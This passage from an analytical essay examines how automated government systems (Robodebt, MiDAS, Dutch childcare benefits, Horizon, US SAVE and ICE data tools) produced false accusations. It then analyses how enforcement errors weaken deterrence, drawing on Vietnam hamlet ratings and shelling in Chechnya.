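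In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, and conceded a Federal Court case over one woman's debt. A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. Holmes heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She also found that those running the scheme had remarkably little interest in whether it was lawful.

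### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide whether people had committed unemployment benefit fraud. Fraud is a more serious accusation than debt because it requires an intention to deceive. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). State law at the time allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If Joan Pruitt had lived in Michigan and received $1,500 too much through an honest mistake, a finding of fraud could have raised her bill to $7,500.

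In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit against contractors behind MiDAS, claimants alleged that the system spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. They also alleged that it sent people questionnaires and treated a failure to answer within ten days as evidence of fraud. MiDAS examined claims from as early as 2007, so some of the people it questioned had stopped claiming benefits years before and had little reason to expect a letter. Four claimants settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

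The state reviewed the computer's accusations in stages, and the share it overturned varied greatly from stage to stage. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. By the end of 2016, the state had reviewed 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent. Precision in that group was about 7 percent, lower than the 30 percent in the Massachusetts bank match.

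The state then turned to about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017, it had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year, according to State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). People may have been more involved in the original decisions in this group, since InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the 93 percent error rate applied when no human reviewed the computer's findings. If so, human involvement reduced errors, but nearly half the accusations reviewed were still wrong.

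When the review ended that August, the total had grown to 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) says the state reversed 85 percent of the accusations, but that figure probably doesn't cover all the cases and may cover only those the computer decided alone. To reach 85 percent overall, the state would have had to reverse about 80 percent of the cases outside the first group, a far higher share than it was reversing in May. A reversal means only that the state withdrew the finding of fraud, and some of these people may still have received too much by mistake.

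Besides refunding $20.8 million, the state settled a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, for $20 million. The plaintiffs said the state had seized their paychecks and tax refunds without due process. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared the settlement and received more than the agency had falsely claimed from them. The agency had initially estimated that the automatic decisions affected more than 40,000 people, but *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that the state Supreme Court had limited whom the lawyers could represent.

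### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an algorithm was only part of the problem. From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. For some of that time, the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials had similar suspicions, and the tax office has admitted giving 11,000 people extra checks because they had a second nationality. The model could therefore discriminate in selecting people for examination, but it did not determine how much they had to repay.

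The harshest consequences came from the way officials and judges applied the benefits law. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the government pays €10,000 and the parents are supposed to pay €2,000. They pay €1,900. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by about €83, since the parents can show they incurred 99 percent of the cost. Under the rule the tax office applied, they lost the whole benefit and had to repay €10,000. Some families would therefore have faced financial ruin over a €100 shortfall even if the risk model had been perfectly accurate. The country's highest administrative court upheld the tax office's rule until October 2019.

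Officials also treated people as fraudsters without good evidence. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that parents could come under suspicion for filling in a form incorrectly, and could lose their benefits without learning why. In one investigation, the tax office stopped payments to more than 200 families because it suspected the childminding agency they all used. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of these families.

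DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. After they fell behind, penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The same article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports more than 1,600. Neither count shows how many of the children would have stayed at home without the debts.

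The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had failed to see that they were treating citizens unjustly. Parliament had demanded tough action on fraud and passed the law, the tax office had enforced it harshly, and judges had let this continue.

The government has since struggled to work out who the victims were. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a newspaper report that the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and internal documents. If its report is right and each parent received the standard €30,000, the mistakes cost at least €600 million. Paying quickly was reasonable because families had already waited for years,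 but poor records made it hard to pay both quickly and accurately.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in 1999. Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall when no money was missing, and some subpostmasters paid the difference out of their savings. Lloyd writes in *Post Office scandal* that prosecutors wrongly charged around 1,000 people. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, so it often investigated and prosecuted crimes of which it was the supposed victim.

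English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) traces this to an older presumption about "mechanical instruments". Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, however, prosecutors had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use a document it had produced. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that proving this became difficult as computer evidence grew more common, and the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised the rule in 1997. Parliament repealed it, and since 2000 the courts have relied on the presumption instead.

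A defendant can rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but a subpostmaster saw only the totals on her screen. The Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs and the technical staff needed to explain them. If she showed that she had counted the cash correctly, the prosecutor could reply that she had stolen the difference.

It is unclear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. Judges and lawyers may have trusted computers whether or not they had the rule in mind. The Post Office also failed to disclose evidence of Horizon's faults, and might have done so even under a stricter rule. But having to prove that the system was reliable would at least have made the prosecution look for that evidence.

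In 2019, the High Court ruled in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls. Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge who has since led a public inquiry, described the scandal's effect on people as "disastrous" in the first volume of his final report. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) reports that some people had to repay small sums, while others went to prison or died before they received compensation. Williams found that Post Office staff, some of them senior, had known or should have known that Horizon could make mistakes, yet the Post Office had maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

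The rest of his report will cover how this happened. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said it would be published in September 2026 at the earliest, and that police were waiting for it before recommending criminal charges. By the end of that month, the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In October, the government also announced an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. One such program, Capture, was probably faulty too.

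### Reform in 2026

Despite the scandal, the presumption is still part of English law. The government took evidence on changing it from January to April 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing it in an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Under her plan, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a court could accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it or if nobody could reasonably do so. Otherwise, the court would have to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

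Chakrabarti's amendment seems a sensible compromise. The Ministry of Justice had warned, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The amendment would have spared them from doing so when nobody disputed the evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in other countries. In Germany, for example, systems must pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output.

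Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister agreed to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle criminal cases. These rules could require prosecutors to disclose more about a system, but Arbuthnot complained that the plan left the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how someone could prove a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 that spring without Chakrabarti's clause.

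### Faulty software and faulty rules

Horizon malfunctioned, sometimes failing to record a branch's transactions accurately. Robodebt's computers divided yearly incomes by 26, as the department intended, and still produced false accusations. Most of the known problems with MiDAS also seem to have come from its rules, although a system that large may have had bugs as well. In the Dutch case, the law and the officials enforcing it could turn a €100 mistake into a €10,000 debt without any software fault.

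| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of error | A rule that averaged yearly income | Rules that inferred fraud without evidence of intent | Full repayment for small mistakes, and officials who presumed fraud | Faults in accounting software |
| Human review before the accusation | Little or none | None in fully automated cases | Officials examined cases but often treated mistakes as fraud | Investigators and prosecutors trusted the software |
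| What the accused had to do | Find old payslips | Answer a questionnaire or appeal | Document childcare costs and payments | Produce evidence that the software was faulty |
| Time until an official finding or admission of fault | About 4 years | About 3 years | About 13 years | About 20 years |
| What ended the practice | A Federal Court challenge | The state stopped automatic decisions as claimants began to sue | Public pressure and a change of approach by the highest administrative court | The Post Office stopped prosecuting by 2015, and subpostmasters later won in court |

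The times in the table run from the start of each practice to a court ruling, an official review or a government concession. The people affected had complained much earlier. MiDAS probably came to light fastest because it made very many accusations in under two years and claimants quickly found lawyers. Horizon's faults were intermittent and appeared in separate branches, so each subpostmaster could seem to be an isolated thief.

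People reviewed the Dutch and Horizon cases before making accusations, so human review alone was not enough to prevent false accusations. Reviewers also needed information from outside the system and a willingness to believe it. That information was payslips for Robodebt, and the error logs or an independent record of a branch's transactions for Horizon.

Ordinary software testing can find a fault like Horizon's if the testers know what the totals should be. Robodebt would have passed the same test, because it correctly divided a yearly income of $26,000 by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight. To find the mistake, someone had to check whether a person with that income had earned $1,000 in each fortnight when they claimed benefits. The department could have checked this for a few hundred people before sending any bills.

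Abolishing the presumption that computers work would likewise help a defendant in a case like Horizon, but it would do little for someone accused under a faulty rule. The Australian government could have proved that its computer was working perfectly and still have had no evidence of what the woman earned while she was on benefits.

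## Joined government files in United States citizenship and immigration checks

In November 2025, Anthony Nel opened a letter from his county election office in Texas that gave him 30 days to prove he was a US citizen. Nel was born in South Africa, had been a citizen for more than ten years and owned a US passport. He hadn't taken the passport to the office by the deadline, so the county cancelled his voter registration, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*. As with people who didn't answer a Robodebt letter, the government acted against him because he hadn't disproved its suspicion in time.

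The suspicion came from Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a federal search system that the Trump administration had joined to Social Security records earlier that year. Joining files is the obvious way to fill gaps in one of them, and SAVE has tested this approach on tens of millions of people.

### How SAVE looks for a citizen

Congress ordered the system in 1986 so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. States began using it to check voters in 2005, but officials had to look up each person separately by immigration number. States often don't know these numbers, and US citizens by birth don't have them. In *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, Sauer, the government's lawyer before the Supreme Court, describes these limits and how the 2025 overhaul removed them.

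An official now uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE first looks for each person in Social Security records and checks whether they are listed as a citizen and whether they are listed as dead. If it finds the person but can't confirm citizenship, it searches 16 other federal systems, provided it has an immigration number from the state or from Social Security. An analyst reviews the remaining cases. If the analyst can't confirm citizenship either, SAVE returns an instruction for the state to ask the person for proof, and it never reports that someone is not a citizen.

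It is unclear how many voters have received that review. According to NPR, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote in an October 2025 privacy assessment that searches by Social Security number did not allow a second or third review. States use that kind of search for their voter rolls. Sauer's September 2026 account includes those reviews, so DHS may have added them after Texas ran its voters through the system.

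### Why naturalised citizens get flagged

The Social Security Administration began noting citizenship only about 40 years ago, and it has relied on people to report a change in person, according to Putterman (2026) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. If a woman gets a Social Security number as a green card holder, becomes a citizen ten years later and never tells the agency, her record will be out of date.

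Joining the files can fix this, because DHS has its own record of her naturalisation. But if neither the state nor Social Security has her immigration number, SAVE may not find that record.

Nel's case is harder because he became a citizen automatically as a teenager when his parents naturalised, without having to apply himself. Someone like him can be listed as a green card holder in both the Social Security file and the immigration file, and the match makes the wrong status look correct. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE, warns in a fact sheet that the system may not recognise such people. The State Department's passport records could have shown that Nel was a citizen. DHS has since linked SAVE to those records, but election officials search them by passport number, which a voter roll is unlikely to contain.

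### What the states found

By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,270, as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in WVIA's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The government had not released an error rate, but some states and counties had followed up on the voters flagged in their jurisdictions.

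| Place | Voters checked | Flagged | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 18 million | 2,724 | About 20% were citizens, whom counties reinstated. The state referred 117 people for investigation of possible illegal voting. |
| Utah | 71,314 whose citizenship was unclear from driving licence records | 8,836 | Staff cleared all but 486. By January 2026 the state had confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. |
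| Louisiana | About 2.9 million | 403 | About 80 had voted at least once since the 1980s. |
| Charlotte County, Florida | 176,000 | 15 | Two had already proved their citizenship, and officials had added three to the roll by mistake. |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | Not reported | 207 | Of the 60 who had voted, 8 were noncitizens and 52 were eligible. |

If a fifth of the Texas flags were wrong, SAVE wrongly flagged only about one voter in 33,000. The share of flags that were wrong is much higher because so few of the voters checked were noncitizens. A fifth is a minimum, since it counts only citizens who came forward.

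In Denton County, where Nel lives, officials sent notices to 84 people. Fourteen proved their citizenship. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but someone had registered them anyway. The county cancelled the registrations of the other 56, including Nel's, because they had not proved their citizenship in time. The share of citizens among the 84 could therefore be from 18 percent, if Nel was the only citizen among the 56, to 83 percent, if all of them were citizens. The share may be nearer the lower figure, because more than half of the people flagged across Texas appear to have been inactive voters who had never voted, and many may have been registered by mistake when they got a driving licence.

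Texas could have settled some cases without writing to anyone, because its driving licence agency asks people who register to vote there for proof of citizenship and keeps the documents. The state did not check these documents before sending names to the counties. In Travis County, which includes Austin, SAVE flagged 97 voters. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*, by FactCheck.org, reports that 11 of them had already shown proof, based on an investigation by ProPublica and the Texas Tribune, while The Washington Times (2026) gives 65, based on the county's complaint to DHS.

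Missouri also sent its counties lists of suspected noncitizens. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* reports that in December 2025, more than 70 county election clerks from both parties complained that the lists named people they knew to be citizens, including some they had registered at naturalisation ceremonies. The complaint includes no error rate. Polk County, Florida, confirmed that 69 flagged voters were noncitizens but could not tell Putterman how many people SAVE had flagged or how many were citizens, so nobody can calculate SAVE's precision there.

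People who were cleared did not always get their vote back. Two weeks before the November 2026 election, Maricopa County's recorder still listed 24 of the 52 eligible voters as "not eligible", according to KJZZ's *Mayes* (2026). North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began. State officials later confirmed that citizens on the list could still vote, but Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) warns that the letters may have led some to think they couldn't. In Utah, more than 4,000 people who had not answered the state's requests for proof were sent ballots for federal races only. SAVE was only part of the cause, because that restriction also depended on a state law requiring proof of citizenship.

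### The 99 percent accuracy target

DHS has cut SAVE's target accuracy rate from 99 to 97 percent, The Washington Times reported in May 2026. Actual accuracy fell from 99 percent in 2024 to 98 percent in 2025. USCIS told Congress that cases had become more complex and that it had lost experienced staff in the government's 2025 buyouts.

These rates measure how often USCIS staff reached the right answer in manual reviews, not how often a flagged voter is a noncitizen. Suppose staff review 10,000 people, of whom 9,700 are citizens, and get 98 percent of each group right. They will leave 194 citizens and 294 noncitizens unconfirmed, so citizens will make up about 40 percent of the people flagged.

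Multiplying the rates by 65 million would not give a valid estimate of how many citizens SAVE has wrongly flagged, because most voters never needed a manual review and, if the 2025 privacy assessment was right, many of those who needed one did not get it.

### The government's case

The best argument for SAVE is that it confirms most people's citizenship quickly and without bothering them. In Utah, it cleared about 62,500 of the 71,314 people whose citizenship was unclear from the state's licence records. Without it, the state might have had to write to all of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court upholds Trump's expanded data checks to spot noncitizens* (2026) reports that Texas told the Court it had checked its entire roll in bulk and for free. Federal law also requires states to keep their rolls accurate, and some of the people SAVE flagged were noncitizens.

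Sauer argues that SAVE doesn't disqualify anyone, because it only reports to a state whether the federal government can confirm someone's citizenship. If a state then cancels a citizen's registration, he says, the state caused the injury. That distinction matters legally, but it leaves out how states use the result. Texas told its counties to treat the flags as weak matches and investigate them, but didn't explain how. The head of the county election officials' association heard from some counties, and most of those had simply sent letters. Texas law then required counties to cancel the registration of anyone who didn't reply within 30 days. These voters had no equivalent of the 1988 matching law's requirement that federal agencies verify most hits before cutting someone's benefits.

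A request for documents is a small burden for citizens with a passport at hand, but a larger one for those without easy access to proof of citizenship. In a survey cited by NPR, 7 percent of adult citizens in Texas did not have easy access to such proof. Without his passport, Nel would have needed his South African birth certificate and a parent's naturalisation certificate.

### The courts

In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expanded SAVE system, ruling that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. A federal judge in Florida disagreed and ordered DHS to restore it for four states that had settled a lawsuit with the department. DHS was under contradictory orders for a time, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS, USCIS, DOGE Overhaul Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements Database*.

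The Supreme Court revived the system in September. The majority thought a 1996 law probably allowed DHS to get citizenship information from other agencies. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson and two colleagues dissented, partly because of the risk to citizens with outdated records. The order lasts only while the appeals continue, according to the Supreme Court's *No. 26A308* (2026), so the justices have not finally decided whether the system is legal. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, which limited the order's effect on the midterms.

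### The California list

The administration also made its own lists of suspected noncitizens. DHS had obtained full or partial voter rolls from at least 47 states, and investigators compared them with government databases. The rolls typically contained names, addresses and registration status, but only sometimes birth dates, according to Reuters' *How Trump's noncitizen voter lists could affect the midterms* (2026). This made false matches more likely than in a SAVE search by full Social Security number.

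In July 2026, Trump claimed that 250,000 noncitizens were registered in four states, including California. Federal officials later admitted that the figure was an upper limit. In October, they sent California a list of 20,930 "likely" noncitizens and demanded that election officials set aside those people's ballots until someone verified their citizenship. The Justice Department warned that officials who knowingly counted noncitizens' ballots could face prosecution.

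Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles could not find 8,880 of the people listed, or 42 percent, on California's current voter roll, according to Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026). Some had probably moved or died, and the researchers may have missed some matches, so the 42 percent is not an estimate of how many were citizens. The researchers identified at least 22 apparent citizens and warned that there could be many more. According to Joffe-Block's *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (2026), more than half of the 81 people listed in Santa Cruz County weren't registered there, and some had birth dates in the future, such as 2044.

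California refused to set the ballots aside, and the Justice Department sued. A district judge and an appeals court rejected the department's request, both citing the danger to eligible voters, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's DOJ Ends California Suit Over Suspected Noncitizen Voters After Midterm Losses* reports that the department dropped the case three days after the election, a week before a hearing that might have revealed how DHS made the list. The department said the ballots would by then be mixed inseparably with others.

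Two other rulings may matter more in the future. In October, Sooknanan struck down the Justice Department's project to collect state voter rolls and tell states whom to remove, partly because the department had ignored SAVE's known errors. The department has appealed. The night before the election, another judge in Washington ruled that neither the Justice Department nor DHS had authority to give election officials lists of supposed noncitizens.

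By then, the Justice Department had charged about 236 people with offences related to voting fraud since Trump took office, according to the Cato Institute's *Election Policy Roundup #34*. Prosecutors can't charge everyone who breaks the law, so this isn't a count of noncitizen voters. But if hundreds of thousands of noncitizens had voted, such an intensive search would probably have led to more charges.

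### Tax, benefit and travel records

USCIS has built what it calls a "data lake" of tax, employment, medical and biometric records from several agencies, according to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*. Deporting someone usually requires knowing where they live, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, has also sought addresses directly from the agencies that hold them.

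In April 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to confirm the addresses of people whom ICE was investigating for crimes such as ignoring a deportation order. ICE asked the IRS about 1.28 million people, but because of missing data the IRS could match only about 47,000, less than 4 percent. Tax law required ICE to supply an address before the IRS could release one. In February 2026, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken this rule about 42,700 times by answering requests that lacked a proper address.

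A July 2025 agreement also gave ICE access to the records of about 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. A federal judge first blocked the use of data from the states that had sued, then allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that airport security officials were giving ICE lists of passengers, which it could compare with its own list of people to deport. ICE also buys data from commercial brokers, including addresses and car locations recorded by licence plate readers.

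### ImmigrationOS and Mobile Fortify

ICE pays the software company Palantir to bring such records together. A contract of about $30 million, which became public in April 2025, calls for a system called ImmigrationOS that would help ICE choose whom to arrest, follow each case through to deportation and track, with "near real-time visibility", people who leave on their own. These are ICE's requirements and don't show how well the system works. Tracking departures may be especially difficult, because the United States has never recorded everyone who leaves by land.

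More is known about another Palantir tool, ELITE. The technology news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ELITE shows officers a map of possible targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Showing a score is more honest than presenting every address as certain, but the score is useful only if about 90 percent of addresses scored 90 out of 100 are current. Court testimony has shown that officers use ELITE, but not how accurate its scores are.

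Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets officers photograph someone's face and search for it among roughly 200 million government images. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. That figure doesn't show how many results were right. In one Oregon case reported by 404 Media, the app gave two different names for the same woman, so at least one had to be wrong.

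The consequences depend on how much officers trust the result. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told his staff that it treated a match as a "definitive" determination of status and that officers could disregard a birth certificate. If so, the person stopped may have better evidence than the app but no way to make the officer accept it.

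### Living people in the death records

Most errors in these systems seem to be accidental, but in April 2025 The New York Times and The Washington Post reported that the Social Security Administration had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its database of deaths, allegedly on purpose. Banks, employers and benefit agencies consult this database, so someone listed as dead can lose access to a bank account or be unable to work legally. Leland Dudek, the agency's acting head, reportedly told staff that the immigrants' "financial lives" would be terminated.

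The White House said the people had criminal records or links to terrorism, and that losing the ability to work would encourage them to leave. The Washington Post reported that Social Security staff had checked some of the youngest, who included teenagers, and found no sign of crimes. The agency reportedly also renamed the file the "ineligible master file", which might make the entries technically less false. But anyone who still used it as a list of the dead would wrongly conclude that these people had died.

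Unlike SAVE, this plan depended on the file's reputation for accuracy, because banks act on death entries that they expect to be true. If officials often listed living people as dead, banks would have a reason to check before closing accounts, and the entries would become less effective. The first few thousand false entries could still do a lot of harm before that happened, especially to people who would have to risk arrest by visiting a government office to prove they were alive.

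### What the errors stopped

The new version of SAVE checked 65 million voters in sixteen months, which the old version could not have done. Despite errors in the results, Texas counties cancelled registrations because state law treated an unanswered letter as sufficient grounds. In California, the Justice Department had to persuade judges to act on its unverified list, and the request failed partly because the list was of poor quality.

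Better data might not have allowed the California plan to go ahead, because the courts also doubted that the federal government had the authority to carry it out. Even perfect matching would not have produced the large purges that some of the plan's supporters expected and its opponents feared, since officials found few noncitizens to remove wherever they investigated the flags. Poor data more clearly limited enforcement in the case of the tax records, because the IRS could match so few of the people ICE asked about.

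## How much accuracy political control requires

Errors can make people harder to find. They can also weaken a government by making its threats less effective, because someone who expects punishment whatever she does has little reason to obey.

### The incentive to obey

Suppose a government bans protests, and Joan Pruitt is deciding whether to join one. The chance that the government punishes her is *q1* if she goes and *q0* if she stays home, since police sometimes mistake bystanders for protesters. If the punishment costs her *F*, her incentive to stay home is:

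(*q1* − *q0*)*F*

Pruitt will obey if this incentive is more than protesting is worth to her. With *F* = 100, *q1* = 0.5 and *q0* = 0.05, the incentive is 45. If the police start making more mistakes and *q0* rises to 0.4, it falls to 10, even though protesting is no safer than before. If protesting is worth 20 to her, she stays home in the first case and protests in the second. The incentive would also fall to 10 if *q0* stayed at 0.05 but the police caught fewer protesters and *q1* dropped to 0.15.

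The government could restore the incentive to 45 by raising the penalty to 450. But people who obey would then face an expected loss of 180, compared with 5 originally, and many would have good reason to leave the country or to support anyone who promised to replace the government.

The incentive depends on the gap between the two probabilities, not on the share of punished people who are guilty. Suppose 1,000 people protest in a city of a million. At the original rates, police punish 500 protesters and about 50,000 people who stayed home, so only about 1 percent of those punished protested. Every resident still has an incentive of 45 to stay home. A system whose flags are nearly all wrong can therefore deter people, as long as breaking the rule makes punishment much more likely.

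Economists developed this reasoning to study courts. In 1986, Ivan Png showed that wrongly holding careful people liable for accidents weakens the incentive to be careful, just as letting careless people escape liability does. Kaplow and Shavell's *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (1994) examined why reducing such errors is valuable and how the errors affect the best size and probability of penalties. A more accurate court can deter people as effectively with smaller penalties. These economists asked what would be best for society, including the people a court wrongly punishes. A dictator may ignore those people's losses but still has to worry about how they respond.

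The formula assumes that Pruitt knows both probabilities, cares only about her average loss, and can only protest or stay home. In practice, people may overestimate what the police can see, which strengthens deterrence. Anger about a neighbour's wrongful arrest may also make protesting worth more to them. Averages can also hide differences between groups. If police make nearly all their mistakes about one ethnic minority, its members may have little incentive to obey, while everyone else still has a strong one.

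### Selective and indiscriminate violence

Civil wars test this argument under extreme conditions, because armies often can't tell rebels from other villagers. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, which an army aims at particular people for what it thinks they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which it aims at a whole village or group. The distinction doesn't depend on how many people the army kills.

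Selective violence requires detailed information, and the most effective way to get it is to ask individuals, according to *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). This explains why denunciation is so common in civil wars. Selective violence isn't always accurate, because informers may lie to settle grudges, but it can still work if helping the rebels is considerably more dangerous than refusing to help them.

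Indiscriminate violence brings *q0* close to *q1*. If the rebels can protect people who join them, joining may be safer than obeying, which makes the incentive to obey negative. Kalyvas proposes in *A Logic of Indiscriminate Violence*, a chapter of the same book, that such violence is counterproductive in civil wars. He argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that armies use it anyway mainly because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. Indiscriminate violence is more likely when one side is far stronger and has little information, and most armies eventually switch to selective violence.

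### Computer-scored hamlets in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, the United States used a computer to rate the security of South Vietnamese hamlets, and the ratings influenced where it bombed. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used a quirk of this system to measure the bombing's effects.

From July 1969, American advisers answered 169 questions about security, politics and economic conditions in each hamlet. The computer grouped most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it first treated five grades, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely. It then updated these probabilities using estimates of how often hamlets of each grade would produce each answer. This gave an average score between 1 and 5, which the computer rounded to a whole number. It combined the rounded scores into one grade for the hamlet.

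Rounding could give nearly identical hamlets different grades. In a simplified version with two topics, a hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.5 would get an A, while one scoring 4.7 and 4.49 would get a B. Military planners saw only the final grade. Dell and Querubin recalculated the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just above and just below each threshold.

In the quarter after a rating, air or artillery fire struck near inhabited areas in 28 percent of months on average. The figure was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, although the two groups had been similar beforehand. In 1969, when the computer produced grades but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a threshold made no significant difference to bombing. The grades also had no measurable effect on where ground troops operated, so later differences between the hamlets were probably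 due to bombing.

The bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, and weakened the government that the United States was trying to support.

| Outcome | Effect of average bombing, compared with none |
|---|---|
| The village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | Up 27 percentage points |
| The Viet Cong's local political organisation was active | Up 25 points |
| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians | Up 9 points |
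| The local government collected taxes | Down 25 points |
| Residents had access to a primary school | Down 16 points |
| Households took part in non-communist civic groups | Down 13 points |

The damage also lowered hamlets' later grades, which made planners more likely to bomb them again. A planner who saw only the grades could have taken the decline as a reason for more bombing.

The grades were crude, partly because some of the computer's probabilities came from a survey of officers whose answers varied widely, but large changes in a hamlet's score tracked real changes in its security. The more serious problem was that even a correct grade didn't identify which residents were fighters. If planners had known who the fighters were, half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common type of aircraft, would still have landed more than 447 feet from the target.

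The study doesn't isolate the effect of error, because it doesn't compare these strikes with more precise ones. Its findings also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade. Planners would have bombed places where they had detailed intelligence about important targets whatever their grade, and those strikes may have worked better.

A second comparison gives some support to a more selective approach. The US Army relied on heavy firepower, while the Marine Corps placed small units in villages, where residents who trusted them could help identify insurgents. Dell and Querubin found that hamlets just inside the Marines' region had fewer Viet Cong attacks than those just inside the Army's. The Marines also provided more public services, so better information may explain only part of the difference.

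### Random shelling in Chechnya

Random violence seems to have reduced rebel attacks in Chechnya, at least for a few months. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near populated places there between 2000 and 2005. Most came from a base that fired at irregular intervals, even when there was no sign of rebels, to make it dangerous for them to move around. Most of the others came from a base where soldiers fired while drunk or by accident.

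Lyall paired each shelled village with an unshelled one that was similar in population, poverty, terrain, earlier rebel attacks and earlier Russian raids. In the shelled villages, average rebel attacks fell from 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after, but in the others they fell only from 2.15 to 2.05. The difference between the two declines, 0.51 attacks, amounts to a 24 percent reduction. The rebels don't seem to have simply shifted their attacks to neighbouring villages, since attacks there did not rise.

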